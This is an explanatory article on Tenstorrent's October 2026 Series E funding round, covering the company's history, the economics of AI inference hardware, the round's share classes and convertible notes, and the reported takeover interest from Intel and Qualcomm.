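# Tenstorrent's $1.5 billion funding round of October 2026

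## Tenstorrent and the business of running AI models

Tenstorrent designs chips for artificial intelligence and sells servers that contain them. On 19 October 2026 it announced that it had raised $1.5 billion in a Series E round of private funding. The investment firms Trace Capital and Innovation X led the round, which valued the company at $6.2 billion, including the new money. Tenstorrent (2026) said it would use the money mainly to deploy its Galaxy servers "at scale", and also to further develop the processor designs it licenses to other chip makers.

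Those servers mostly do inference, which means running an already trained model to answer requests. Training is a large expense that comes before a model is of any use, but inference costs money with every request. It becomes a continuing operating expense for any popular service, according to Move the Needle's *Tenstorrent raises $1.5bn to scale its alternative to Nvidia’s AI computing* (2026). Tenstorrent is competing for a share of that spending. Its customers mostly run open-weight models, which are trained models that developers publish for others to download and run on their own machines.

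### From a basement to whole servers

Ljubisa Bajic, Ivan Hamer and Milos Trajkovic founded Tenstorrent in Toronto in 2016. Bajic had spent about a decade at the processor maker AMD and some time at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. He told Cutress (2021), in *An Interview with Tenstorrent*, that the founders first worked in his basement. By June 2016 they had a portable demonstration box that ran neural networks from end to end on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Jim Keller, who had worked with Bajic at AMD and was by then at Tesla, provided the first outside money. Bajic said he would probably have taken another job without it.

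Keller joined in January 2021 as president and chief technology officer, after two years in charge of chip engineering at Intel. Two years later he and Bajic swapped roles, which made Keller chief executive. In April 2023 Bajic became a part-time adviser.

Tenstorrent's publicity relies a good deal on Keller's reputation, but accounts of what he did differ. When he joined, Tenstorrent (2021) said he had "helped create" several generations of AMD processors, including the Zen design, and the Apple A4 to A7 chips. The October 2026 announcement goes further, calling him the architect of Zen, of Apple's A4 and A5 and of Tesla's self-driving chip. Keller was more modest in the interview with Cutress, where he named Mike Clark as the architect of Zen and Pete Bannon as the architect of the AI engine in the Tesla chip. He said his own part in Zen had a lot to do with moving aside the people who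 thought it impossible, which may well be a more useful skill in a chief executive than designing chips.

The company has grown quickly under him. It had nearly 300 employees in April 2023 (Tenstorrent, 2023) and now has 1,150, according to a Bloomberg figure reported in *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks* (Dina, 2026).

Tenstorrent moved its headquarters from Toronto to Santa Clara, California, in November 2023 and put its shares under a new parent company in Delaware. Hemmadi (2024) showed this from corporate documents in *Tenstorrent quietly relocates to the U.S. as AI chip race heats up*. Two current sources still incorrectly place the company in Toronto: Wheatley (2026), in *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B*, published on the day of the round, and Forge's *Tenstorrent IPO*, a page for investors in private companies. Tenstorrent's website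 lists Santa Clara first among its offices but doesn't label any of them the headquarters. The October announcement has a Santa Clara dateline, but so did the April 2023 statement, which placed the headquarters in Toronto.

Tenstorrent then confirmed its move to Santa Clara. The company's Bob Grim told Hemmadi (2024), in *Tenstorrent says U.S. move was investor-driven part of US$693M fundraise*, that one backer wanted a bigger stake but had internal rules capping what it could hold in a foreign firm. Grim still called Toronto the company's "No. 1 spot" for developing AI hardware.

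What Tenstorrent sells has changed since 2021. Cutress described it that year as a "fabless" chip designer, meaning that it designed chips and wrote software for them, paid a foundry to make the chips, and worked with partners to turn them into systems. In a slide deck from around the start of 2025, Tenstorrent listed three lines of business: licensing designs, selling chips, and selling boards, servers and complete systems. The deck also showed the Galaxy server's development from a 2023 prototype, with 32 older Wormhole chips, to a version for 2025 with the newer Blackhole chip. The Blackhole version arrived somewhat later, with Tenstorrent (2026) announcing its general availability on 28 April 2026. Tenstorrent's *TT-Deploy*, the company's account of its launch event three days later, describes the servers as "in production and shipping in volume".

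Foundries still make the chips, but a company that sells whole servers has to buy memory and other components, assemble and test the machines, and support them after installation. Much of that spending comes before the customer pays. This explains much of why Tenstorrent needed $1.5 billion even though it already had a finished product.

Tenstorrent also continues to license its designs to other companies, including Samsung and LG. Part of this business is based on RISC-V (pronounced "risk five"), an instruction set, which is the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out. Intel and AMD processors use an instruction set called x86, and most phones use one from Arm, which charges other companies for the right to build on it. RISC-V is an open specification, so anyone may design a processor for it without paying a licence fee. A finished design still takes years of engineering, and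 Tenstorrent charges for its own, a general-purpose processor called Ascalon. It also licenses its Tensix cores, the repeated units that do the computation in its AI chips, which have small RISC-V processors inside them.

### One request, from prompt to answer

When someone pastes a long contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often only part of a word. The contract and the question might come to 10,000 tokens. The model is a set of numbers called weights. A model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. To process one token, the machine multiplies by each weight and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion operations per token.

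The machine then works in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the prompt. All 10,000 tokens are there from the start, so it can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to all of them. In the second, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. It cannot start on the fifth token until it has the fourth, because each token depends on all those before it. So the machine has to fetch the whole 70 gigabytes again for every token.

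Wccftech lists a Galaxy server at 23 petaflops, or 23 million billion low-precision operations a second, with a terabyte of main memory that can deliver 16 terabytes of data a second (its memory bandwidth).

Prefill on the contract takes 1.4 million billion operations. At full speed, the server needs 61 milliseconds to do them but only 4.4 milliseconds to fetch the weights, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. Decoding one token takes only 6 microseconds of arithmetic, but fetching the weights still takes 4.4 milliseconds, some 700 times as long, so the arithmetic units are idle almost the whole time. This user can get at most about 230 tokens a second. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would double that limit, but adding arithmetic capacity would not raise it.

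The server can do about 1,440 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and each byte of weights is used in two operations per token. It therefore has to process roughly 720 tokens at once before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, becomes the limit. A long prompt easily exceeds that number, but decoding for a single user processes only one token at a time.

All of these are upper limits, calculated as if every part ran at its rated peak and the server's 32 chips lost no time passing results to one another. Real machines run below their rated peak and lose some time to communication between chips.

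Prefill determines the time to first token, which is how long a user waits before any text appears. Decode determines the tokens per second per user, which is how fast the answer appears after that.

### What the machine has to remember

During decode, the machine also has to fetch data about all the earlier tokens, which the model uses to choose the next one. Each layer of the model computes two sets of numbers for every token: a key, used to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information used in processing those later tokens. These numbers do not change once computed, so the machine stores them in the KV cache. Without the cache, it would have to process the entire contract again for each word of the summary. Prefill fills the cache, and each step of decode rereads all of it and adds one entry.

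A model of this size might have 80 layers, each storing 1,024 one-byte numbers for a token's key and another 1,024 for its value. That makes 164 kilobytes per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for the contract, which is small next to 70 gigabytes of weights. At 100,000 tokens, the cache would take up a substantial 16 gigabytes, and every user needs a separate one.

Where the machine keeps all this greatly affects its speed, because it has two kinds of memory. SRAM sits on the chip beside the arithmetic units. It is extremely fast, but each bit takes several transistors, so there is little room for it. DRAM sits in separate chips and holds far more data per dollar, but delivers it far more slowly. By Wccftech's figures, one Galaxy server has 6.2 gigabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 2.9 petabytes a second, about 180 times that of its DRAM, but the DRAM holds about 160 times as much. The 70-gigabyte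 model would need the SRAM of twelve servers.

Tenstorrent uses GDDR6, a type of DRAM common on graphics cards. The leading GPUs (graphics processors, which now do most of the world's AI work) use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a faster, more expensive type of DRAM that stacks memory chips on top of each other.

### Sharing the machine

Nobody buys a server to answer one person at a time. Since the machine has to fetch every weight anyway, it can apply each one to the next token of several users' answers before it moves on. The number of requests it serves together is the batch size. The weights are a shared cost, but the caches are not, so in the example each step has to move 70 gigabytes plus 1.6 for every user. Dividing by 16 terabytes a second gives these ceilings:

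| Batch size | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second, whole server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 223 | 223 |
| 8 | 193 | 1,540 |
| 64 | 92 | 5,860 |
| 256 | 33 | 8,370 |

Adding users increases the server's total output but slows each user, and this tradeoff worsens as the number of users grows. Going from one user to eight slows each user by about 14% and increases total output almost sevenfold. Going from 64 to 256 slows each user by nearly two thirds and increases total output by only 43%, because by then most of the traffic is caches, which users can't share.

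The best row for an operator depends on the work. Thirty-three tokens a second is still faster than most people read, so a cheap chatbot can run near the bottom of the table. A program that takes hundreds of steps in a row benefits from the higher speeds near the top, because each step has to wait for the one before it. The server costs the same either way, so the cost per token falls as the batch grows. A seller can quote the speed from the first row and the cost from the last, even though the machine can't achieve both at once, so a buyer needs to know the batch size to judge a quoted speed.

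Because prefill and decode strain different parts of a machine, some suppliers now give each phase its own hardware. Ward-Foxton (2026), in *Tenstorrent Unveils Next-Gen Servers for Fast Tokens, No Disaggregation Needed*, described this "disaggregated" inference as a growing trend, which Tenstorrent was going against by using one kind of chip for both phases. Keller argues that models keep changing and that specialised hardware will stop working well when they do. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the idle arithmetic units in the decode example are a real drawback of his approach. He took a similar position in 2021, when he told Cutress that an earlier Tenstorrent chip could have been 20 to 30% more efficient had it handled only inference, but that he thought it worth giving that up for a chip that could also train models.

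## The terms of the October 2026 round

Tenstorrent raised $1.5 billion and announced a post-money valuation of $6.2 billion, which includes the new money. Its pre-money valuation, which is what the company and its investors agreed it was worth without that money, was therefore $4.7 billion. Tenstorrent's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so these valuations come from what investors paid for new shares. If all the money bought new shares at a single price, the buyers own 1.5/6.2 of the company, or about 24%.

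Tenstorrent's value rose 1.8-fold in a little under two years, from $2.6 billion just after the 2024 round to $4.7 billion just before this one. Press reports mostly compared the $2.6 billion with the $6.2 billion valuation after this round. Dina, citing Bloomberg, called the new valuation more than double the old one, and the ratio is 2.4. But the $6.2 billion includes the $1.5 billion in cash that investors had just put in, so the 1.8-fold rise is a fairer comparison.

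The $2.6 billion figure is a bit uncertain. It comes from a Bloomberg report in Fortune, *Bezos backs AI chipmaker vying with Nvidia at $2.6 billion value* (2024). Tenstorrent announced a Series D round of over $693 million at a pre-money valuation of $2 billion, according to insideHPC's *Tenstorrent Closes $693M+ Series D Round* (2024). Those add up to nearly $2.7 billion, the figure Hemmadi gave. The rise from $2.7 billion is about 1.7-fold.

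A valuation of $4.7 billion is fairly ordinary for an AI company in 2026. The law firm Cravath (2026) put the median pre-money valuation of AI companies at Series D, one round earlier than Tenstorrent's, at $4.2 billion by mid-year, compared with $644 million for companies outside AI. Across all industries, valuations at Series D and later had risen 139% since 2025. A general rise in valuations may therefore explain much of the increase in Tenstorrent's.

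### Ten years of share prices

A company's valuation can rise because each share is worth more or because there are more shares, and only the first makes existing shareholders richer. The private-share marketplace Forge publishes a price for every class of share that Tenstorrent has sold. It estimates valuations from certificates of incorporation, the legal documents in which a company sets out its classes of shares and their rights. Forge's *Tenstorrent stock* gives this history:

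| Date | Class | Amount | Price per share | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2016 | Seed | $0.6 million | $0.88 | $2.3 million |
| Aug 2017 | A-1 | $11.9 million | $4.91 | $50 million |
| Apr 2020 | B-1 | $20.3 million | $9.12 | $138 million |
| May 2021 | C-1 | $180 million | $59.45 | $1 billion |
| May 2021 | C-2 | $33 million | $38.64 | $1 billion |
| Aug 2023 | D-2 | $100 million | $67.00 | $1.71 billion |
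| Dec 2024 | D-1 | $645 million | $78.83 | $2.61 billion |
| Oct 2026 | E-1 | $815 million | $111.23 | $6.2 billion |
| Oct 2026 | E-2 | $685 million | $81.08 | $6.2 billion |

Someone who bought D-1 shares in December 2024 has seen the price rise from $78.83 to $111.23, a gain of 41%, or about 20% a year. That is a good return, but much smaller than the 2.4-fold rise in valuation reported in headlines. Most of the difference comes from new shares. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 33 million shares after Series D and 55.7 million now.

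Tenstorrent's share price rose more than sixfold between April 2020 and May 2021, a period in which Keller joined the company. Tenstorrent then raised over $200 million at a $1 billion valuation, in a round led by the fund manager Fidelity. In the more than five years since, the valuation has risen sixfold, but the share price has less than doubled.

Outside checks on the price are thin. Baillie Gifford, a Scottish fund manager, runs the Schiehallion Fund, which owns D-1 shares. The fund carried them at $10.0 million in September 2024, according to Baillie Gifford's *The Schiehallion Fund Valuation 30 September 2024* (2024). Fourteen months later the figure was $9.95 million, in *The Schiehallion Fund Limited Valuation as at 30 November 2025* (2025). Funds often keep a private holding near its last transaction price until there is a new one, so this is weak evidence that the business had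 stood still. It does at least show no sign of a rise before 2026. (It also shows that Tenstorrent was selling Series D shares months before it announced the round.)

Trading in existing shares also provides little independent evidence of Tenstorrent's valuation. In late October 2026, Forge had two active bids for the company's shares, worth $210,050 in total. Nasdaq Private Market's *Tenstorrent Stock* (2026) gives an estimated share price of $108.95 on 3 November. That is close to the E-1 price, but the estimate is partly based on published valuations, so it can't independently confirm them. The same page displays a highest bid of $260.80 and a lowest offer of $188.50. These numbers are probably placeholders, because in a working market a buyer bidding more than the seller's asking price would already have bought the shares.

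### Why Series E had two prices

According to Forge's figures, 46% of the Series E money bought E-2 shares at $81.08, 27% less than the E-1 price. This changes the calculations at the start of this section. The $6.2 billion valuation appears to count every share at the E-1 price of $111.23, including the 8.5 million sold at $81.08. On that basis, the Series E investors own 15.8 million of the 55.7 million shares, or 28% of the company, and everyone else's shares are worth $4.45 billion, not $4.7 billion. At the round's average price of about $95 a share, the whole company would be worth $5.3 billion.

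The most likely reason for the gap is that the E-2 buyers invested earlier, through convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares when the company next sells some. In return for investing early, its holders usually get a discount on the new share price or a valuation cap, which limits the valuation at which their loan converts. If a note has both, the holder normally gets whichever produces the lower price.

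In May 2026 a broker was offering investors a stake in such a note. Gracia Group's *Tenstorrent* (2026) lists a 15% discount into Series E, a cap of $3.2 billion and a final closing date of 1 June 2026. A 15% discount on the E-2 price of $111.23 gives $94.55 a share. Dividing the cap by the roughly 40 million shares that existed before the round gives a lower price of about $80, which is better for the holder and within about 1% of the $81.08 that Forge lists.

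The earlier rounds fit the same pattern. The D-2 price is exactly 15% below the D-1 price, and Forge dates the D-2 class to August 2023, when Tenstorrent was selling convertible notes. The C-2 price is 35% below the C-1 price. The E-2 shares therefore very likely came from converted notes, but this is not proven, because Tenstorrent did not mention notes in its October announcement and the terms come from a single broker's listing.

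The notes probably grew out of a more conventional plan. Tenstorrent had been in talks to raise at least $800 million at about $3.2 billion pre-money in a round led by Fidelity, according to The Information's *Tenstorrent Nears $3 Billion Valuation in Fidelity-Led Round*. McIntyre (2025) summarised that report on 19 November 2025 in *Tenstorrent’s value could soar past US$3B on new fundraise*. The cap on the notes is also $3.2 billion. Selling notes would have let Tenstorrent take the money straight away and set the final share price later.

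If that is right, investors committed nearly half of the "October" money by the start of June, on terms tied to the 2025 valuation. The notes in Gracia Group's listing earned 10% interest "in kind", so Tenstorrent added the interest to the debt instead of paying it. If the average note ran for six months, about $33 million of the $685 million would be interest that turned into shares, not cash from investors. More importantly, only the E-1 buyers, who provided a little over half of the money, agreed to pay the price on which the $6.2 billion is based.

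Nasdaq Private Market splits the round slightly differently, with $712 million in E-2 shares and $788 million in E-1. It dates all of the E-2 shares and $575 million of the E-1 shares to 26 August, and the remaining $213 million to 19 October, the day of the announcement. So 86% of the round may have been in place about eight weeks before the announcement. Both marketplaces' figures add up to exactly $1.5 billion, which suggests that each adjusted part of its split to match the announced total. The $27 million difference between their splits is too small to affect the argument.

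Tenstorrent had previously counted earlier notes as part of a later round. Its $693 million Series D included notes from 2023, Hemmadi reported. BetaKit's *Samsung, Hyundai, Kia back AI chip manufacturer Tenstorrent in $100-million USD round* reported that those notes raised $100 million, including $30 million from the carmaker Hyundai and $20 million from its affiliate Kia. The Logic's *Tenstorrent raises US$100M led by Hyundai, Samsung* reported that the company was aiming for $150 million by that September. A spokesperson told BetaKit that the contracts guaranteed conversion at a higher valuation than the previous round's. This protected existing shareholders, and a Canadian venture capitalist told BetaKit that such valuation floors were rare.

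The records differ on how much of that $693 million came from notes. Nasdaq Private Market lists $48 million of D-2 shares, which add up to $693 million with the D-1 shares. Forge lists $100 million of them, which would put the round $52 million over the announced total.

### Who bought the shares

Tenstorrent named seventeen investors in Series E. Neither of the two leads was among the investors it had named in Series D. A lead investor usually negotiates the price with the company, and the others then decide whether to accept it.

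Ben Mahdavi, who co-founded the venture firm Quiet Capital, founded Trace Capital in 2026. Trace says it makes concentrated, long-term investments, but it is too new to have a record. Roger Monteforte founded Innovation X in 2016 to invest in late-stage private companies, and it reported more than $4.5 billion under management at the end of 2025. Fidelity led the 2021 round and was the planned lead in 2025, but it took part in Series E without leading it. Tenstorrent hasn't explained the change.

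Fidelity, T. Rowe Price, Morgan Stanley and ARK Invest, which manage money for the public or for institutions, also invested. According to a footnote in Tenstorrent's announcement, the T. Rowe Price investors were accounts that T. Rowe Price Associates advises. The firm chose the investment, but its clients own the shares and bear the losses if the price falls. HedgeCo.Net's *Tenstorrent Raised a $1.5 Billion Series E at a $6.2 Billion Valuation* (2026) described rounds like this one as reaching "the balance sheets of asset managers", which isn't quite right for T. Rowe Price.

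Virtu Financial and XTX Markets are electronic trading firms, and Virtu is also a Tenstorrent customer. XTX had already invested in Series D, when its chief technology officer, Joshua Leahy, praised Tenstorrent's open-source software. Sandisk, which makes flash memory, and Cadence Ventures, which belongs to the chip-design software company Cadence, have businesses close to Tenstorrent's. Such investors may want a supplier or customer relationship as well as a return, so they may have reason to accept a price that a purely financial buyer would not.

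Tether Investments, a less obvious backer, belongs to the group behind the largest dollar-linked cryptocurrency. The group has large profits to invest. The rest are Brett Barna, an individual, and the investment firms Maverick Silicon, Protagonist, Agostinelli Group, Troluce Capital and Eclipse, which Forge lists as a backer in every round up to 2023.

The announcement lists Samsung, LG, Hyundai and Bezos Expeditions, which invests for the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, as existing backers but not as buyers in this round. Samsung Securities and AFW Partners, which led Series D, are not listed as buyers either. Tenstorrent introduced its list with the word "including", so some of these investors may have bought shares without being named. But if Samsung, LG and Hyundai did not buy shares, the industrial companies that know Tenstorrent's technology best did not help set its new price.

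### What preferred shares do to a valuation

Series E investors bought preferred shares, which come with rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack. The main one is a liquidation preference. According to Forge, every class of Tenstorrent's preferred shares has a "1x, non-participating" preference. This means that if someone buys the company, a preferred shareholder can either take back the original price of the share or convert it into a common share and split the proceeds with the other common shareholders. Shareholders would convert if that paid more than the original price.

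A post-money valuation ignores this difference because it multiplies the price of the newest preferred share by the total number of shares, as if all shares were equally valuable. For example, suppose an investor pays $20 million for preferred shares that make up 20% of a company, which gives a post-money valuation of $100 million. A buyer will soon pay either $100 million or $40 million for the company, with equal chances. At $100 million, the investor's 20% is worth $20 million. At $40 million, it would be worth only $8 million, so the investor takes the $20 million back instead. The investor gets $20 million either way, so that is a fair price for the shares. But the company is worth $70 million on average, not $100 million, and the other shareholders' 80% is worth $50 million, not $80 million.

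Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev applied the same reasoning to real companies in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They took 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, read the share terms in their legal filings, and used a financial model to value each class of share separately. Reported post-money valuations were on average 48% above their estimates of fair value, and common shares were overvalued by 56%. By their estimates, 65 of the 135 were worth less than $1 billion.

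That 48% doesn't apply to Tenstorrent, because some of the companies in the study had given recent investors much stronger rights. In the study, 30% of companies had promised to pay recent investors before all others, and 15% had guaranteed them a return if the company went public. According to Forge, all of Tenstorrent's preferred shares rank equally, so Series E has no priority over Series A. The shares also carry a 6% non-cumulative dividend, which means the company never has to make up a dividend it skips. These are about the mildest preferences that investors normally ask for.

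They still matter, because Tenstorrent has raised so much money. Forge puts total funding at $2.49 billion, and with a 1x preference on all of it, preferred shareholders can claim that amount before common shareholders get anything. Using Forge's share prices and about 55.7 million shares in total, the proceeds of a sale would divide as follows, ignoring debts and fees:

| Sale price | Per E-1 share | Per E-2 share | Per common share |
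|---|---|---|---|
| $6.2 billion | $111.23 | $111.23 | $111.23 |
| $5 billion | $111.23 | $86.44 | $86.44 |
| $3.1 billion | $111.23 | $81.08 | $24.31 |
| $2 billion | $89.31 | $65.10 | $0 |

If the company sold for half its valuation, the E-1 investors would lose nothing, while an employee's common shares would lose 78% of their value. The second row is close to a real case, since takeover interest earlier in 2026 reportedly reached $5 billion. The E-2 investors would profit at $5 billion and get their money back at $3.1 billion.

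The table applies only to a sale. When a company goes public, its preferred shares usually convert into common shares and lose their preference. The more likely Tenstorrent is to go public, the less the preference is worth and the closer $6.2 billion is to a fair value.

That depends on terms Tenstorrent has not announced. Its press release gave no price per share, no amount for any investor and no details of voting rights or board seats. Nasdaq Private Market lists seven directors, none of them Mahdavi or Monteforte, though its list may be out of date. Tenstorrent also did not say whether any of the money went to existing shareholders selling their shares, which would leave less for building servers.

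The most important missing term is any protection for investors in a stock-market listing. Some late-stage investors negotiate a "ratchet", which gives them extra shares if the company lists below the price they paid. If the E-1 investors had a full ratchet and Tenstorrent listed at $80 a share, they would receive about 2.9 million extra shares, enough to restore the value of their stake to $815 million, and every other shareholder would own a smaller part of the company. A ratchet would make paying $111.23 a share much less risky than it looks, and would make the $6.2 billion valuation weaker evidence of what Tenstorrent is worth.

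## Why the company raised money instead of selling itself

According to Dina, Keller told Bloomberg in October 2026 that Tenstorrent had chosen to raise money instead of selling itself. In May and June the press had reported takeover interest from Intel and Qualcomm, but in July Keller reportedly denied that there had been any acquisition talks with Qualcomm. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, Tenstorrent turned down.

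### The reports and the denials

Bloomberg published the first report on 18 May. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Startup Tenstorrent Is Said to Draw Interest From Rivals* (2026) described "early takeover interest" and conversations with companies including Intel and Qualcomm. Tenstorrent was also talking to investment banks about its options. All of this came from unnamed sources, and the three companies declined to comment, according to Hemmadi's *Intel, Qualcomm interested in acquiring Tenstorrent* (2026).

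Later accounts put the price at about $5 billion, but it's unclear where that figure came from. The Next Web's *Intel and Qualcomm circle Tenstorrent as the NVIDIA-alternative trade comes due* noted in May that Bloomberg had not given a price range or specified whether the buyers wanted the whole company or a minority stake. In October, *Tenstorrent Raised a $1.5 Billion Series E at a $6.2 Billion Valuation* reported interest at "as much as $5 billion" and credited the figure to TechCrunch.

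The Information's *Qualcomm in Talks to Buy Tenstorrent to Expand AI Chip Capabilities* reported a much higher price on 15 June. The price was $8 billion to $10 billion, based on one person with knowledge of the deal, according to Singh's Reuters summary from the same day, *Qualcomm in talks to buy Tenstorrent, The Information reports*. The price could still change, and it was unclear whether it included milestone payments, which a buyer makes only if the company later meets agreed targets. Reuters could not verify the report. Many other outlets repeated the range, but they relied on the same person, so their reports don't confirm it.

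Keller declined to comment on the reported bids in EE Times' *Jim Keller*, an interview published by 27 June. He confirmed only that he had met the chief executives of Intel and Qualcomm, and all the largest cloud companies, to pitch Tenstorrent's designs for licensing. He also hoped for "a big deal", by which he meant selling a licence for Tenstorrent's RISC-V processor. Mujtaba (2026), in *Jim Keller Says Cerebras IPO Was Helpful*, put that hope in a headline with the meetings, where a reader could easily take it to mean a takeover.

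At a media event in Tokyo in early July, Keller "reportedly said" that Tenstorrent had not been in acquisition talks with Qualcomm (Farooque, 2026, *Qualcomm's Tenstorrent Deal Looks Less Likely*). He added that the company was concentrating on its own business in Japan and elsewhere. On 10 July the Taiwanese site TechNews also reported that he had publicly denied the rumour. Farooque's account is second-hand and does not give Keller's exact words.

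Most of these accounts can be reconciled. Keller could have met Qualcomm's chief executive to sell licences while bankers or investors separately explored a sale of the company. Talks about a large licence can also turn into talks about buying the licensor, and the people involved may describe them differently. The July denial, as reported, covered only Qualcomm, so it doesn't contradict the report about Intel. A board can decide against selling after its bankers estimate what the company would fetch, without receiving an offer. But licensing meetings alone can't explain why Tenstorrent was talking to investment banks.

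The Information's report is hard to reconcile with Keller's denial in Tokyo. Either the unnamed source overstated what was going on, or Keller was denying something narrower, such as formal negotiations over a price. The source may have had a motive to overstate, because Tenstorrent was raising money that summer and a high published price would have helped anyone on its side of the negotiations. Keller may have wanted to reassure customers and employees. The research firm Sacra warned in June that unresolved talks could make business customers hesitate to commit to Tenstorrent's products and make it harder to keep key staff.

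The evidence supports real interest from buyers and probably some discussion of a sale. It does not show that anyone made a formal offer.

### What Intel and Qualcomm stood to gain

Intel had the simpler reason to buy Tenstorrent. Its Gaudi AI chips had sold below expectations, and The Next Web argued that Intel needed something to compete with Nvidia in training. Tenstorrent is an odd fit for that need, since its servers mostly do inference. But a deal would have brought back Keller, whom Intel knew from his time running its chip engineering.

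Qualcomm makes most of its money from chips for phones and PCs, and wants to depend less on them. It also relies heavily on Arm's instruction set. The two companies have fought in court over Qualcomm's purchase of Nuvia, a startup that designed Arm-based processors, and Qualcomm won decisively in late 2024. A year later it bought Ventana, which designs RISC-V processors. The research firm Bernstein thought Tenstorrent could be a further hedge against Arm, according to TMGM's *Bernstein Analyzes Potential Qualcomm Acquisition of Tenstorrent*.

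But many of the products Qualcomm would have been buying overlapped with its own. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims* noted that Qualcomm had two AI accelerators due in 2026, the AI200 and AI250, and was developing a server processor, presumably based on Arm. With Ventana and Tenstorrent, it would have had two families of AI chips and three of data-centre processors. The article concluded that the products could hardly justify a price of $8 billion to $10 billion, and that the engineers were a more convincing reason to buy.

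The reported price would be a lot to pay for engineers, at between $7 million and $9 million for each of Tenstorrent's 1,150 employees. Digital Today reported that Qualcomm had paid $2.4 billion to buy Alphawave, which designs high-speed chip connections.

Qualcomm's purchase of Nuvia is the obvious precedent, and the analysts drew different lessons from it. Tom's Hardware took it as evidence that Qualcomm will pay for a strong team and can get good processors years sooner by doing so. Bernstein was more worried that much of Nuvia's engineering talent left after the retention periods, during which a buyer pays key people to stay. Both lessons are reasonable, since Qualcomm got its processors but lost many of the people who could design the next ones. The risk would have been at least as great with Tenstorrent, where so much of the appeal is Keller, who stayed at Intel for only two years.

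Bernstein left its forecasts for Qualcomm unchanged and kept a rating equivalent to "hold". Qualcomm's shares fell about 1% in after-hours trading on the day of the report. The Miami Herald's *Qualcomm eyes $10 billion AI shortcut with Tenstorrent acquisition* suggested that investors might fear Qualcomm was overpaying, but such a small move is weak evidence for any explanation.

Qualcomm did buy another AI company that summer. On 29 July it completed its purchase of Modular, whose software lets developers run AI models on many kinds of chip (Modular, 2026). Chris Lattner, Modular's co-founder and chief executive, became Qualcomm's executive vice president for advanced AI software and platforms. Tenstorrent would also have brought AI software and the people who write it, so Modular may have met part of the same need. But the purchase doesn't show that Qualcomm picked Modular over Tenstorrent,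 because Modular doesn't make chips and Qualcomm must have agreed to the purchase some time before it closed, possibly while the reported Tenstorrent talks were under way.

### Was $8 billion really on offer?

The reported acquisition price was 29% to 61% above the $6.2 billion valuation of the October round. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Tenstorrent turned down a much better deal.

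The $6.2 billion valuation includes the new money from Series E, and Tenstorrent didn't have all of that money in June. The comparable valuation is about $5.4 billion if the company had already collected the money from its convertible notes by then, or $4.7 billion if it had collected none of it. This adjustment widens the gap, making the reported price roughly 1.5 to 2.1 times investors' valuation of the company.

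Part of the gap reflects the price of control. A buyer of the whole company could merge Tenstorrent's products with its own, cut duplicated work and decide who may license the designs. The Series E investors bought about a quarter of the company and can't do any of this alone. Buyers of listed companies often pay around 30% above the market price for control. Adding 30% to $5.4 billion gives about $7 billion, still $1 billion below the bottom of the reported range.

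Milestone payments could account for the rest. Suppose a $9 billion deal paid $6 billion at closing and $3 billion more if Tenstorrent met a sales target, which it had a 40% chance of doing. The deal would be worth $7.2 billion on average, and somewhat less after allowing for the wait. A headline price may also include retention pay for engineers, which other shareholders don't receive.

The share price in the round gives some indication of how firm the $8 billion figure was. Tenstorrent had about 48 million shares before it sold the E-1 class, counting those that the notes appear to have turned into, so a sale at $8 billion would have paid about $165 a share. If Nasdaq Private Market's dates are right, Tenstorrent sold most of the E-1 shares for $111.23 each on 26 August, ten weeks after The Information's report.

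Shareholders with a firm cash offer of $165 would have been giving up a third of it, at least for the time being. They would also normally have used the offer to get a higher price from the new investors. So Qualcomm probably never made a firm offer near $8 billion, or else much of the price depended on milestones. (Another possibility is that shareholders doubted regulators would approve the sale, or thought the company would soon be worth far more.)

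The lower figure is much easier to reconcile with the round. A sale at $5 billion would have paid about $103 a share, slightly less than the E-1 investors paid. If that was the real alternative, Tenstorrent's shareholders gave up very little by staying independent.

### Selling, raising or listing

Price was only part of the decision, because a sale, a private round and a stock-market listing leave people in quite different positions. In general, they compare like this:

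| | Sale | Private round | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and managers | Work for the buyer, or leave | Keep running the company | Keep running it, but must publish results |
| Staff | Get paid for their shares, but may lose their jobs where teams overlap | Own shares that are hard to sell | Can usually sell shares after about six months |
| Existing investors | Get cash or the buyer's shares | Own a smaller part of the company, usually with no payout | Can usually sell shares after about six months |
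| New investors | None | Buy a minority stake, often with special rights | Buy ordinary shares that they can sell at any time |

Tenstorrent's earliest investors probably had the strongest reason to want a sale. The share price has risen almost 23-fold since the Series A round in August 2017, but they can't collect that gain until someone buys their shares. Venture funds usually have to return money to their own backers after about ten years. A private round gives them cash to do that only if the new investors also buy existing shares, and Tenstorrent hasn't announced any such purchases.

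A sale at $8 billion would have been very good for staff, because their common shares would have received $165 each, the same as the preferred shares. The October round instead added more preferred shares that rank ahead of theirs. A listing would usually remove that disadvantage.

The founders' wishes may have mattered less than usual. Bajic had moved to a part-time advisory role in 2023, and Keller, who speaks for the company, is not a founder. Tenstorrent doesn't publish the size of Keller's stake, so outsiders can't tell what he personally gave up or gained.

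Independence is also commercially valuable to a company that licenses its designs. Samsung, a Tenstorrent licensee, makes phone processors that compete with Qualcomm's, and it might have hesitated to build future chips on designs Qualcomm owned. Sacra also raised the concern that Qualcomm could have put its own data centre plans ahead of Tenstorrent's products.

Keller explained the decision by telling Bloomberg that a demonstration of the servers in May was a turning point, and that Tenstorrent could compete on price and take orders too small for its larger rivals, Dina reported. This explains why he was confident that the company could survive alone, but it doesn't fully explain the choice. A successful demonstration also makes a company more attractive to buyers, and Qualcomm could have paid for the same factory orders as the new investors.

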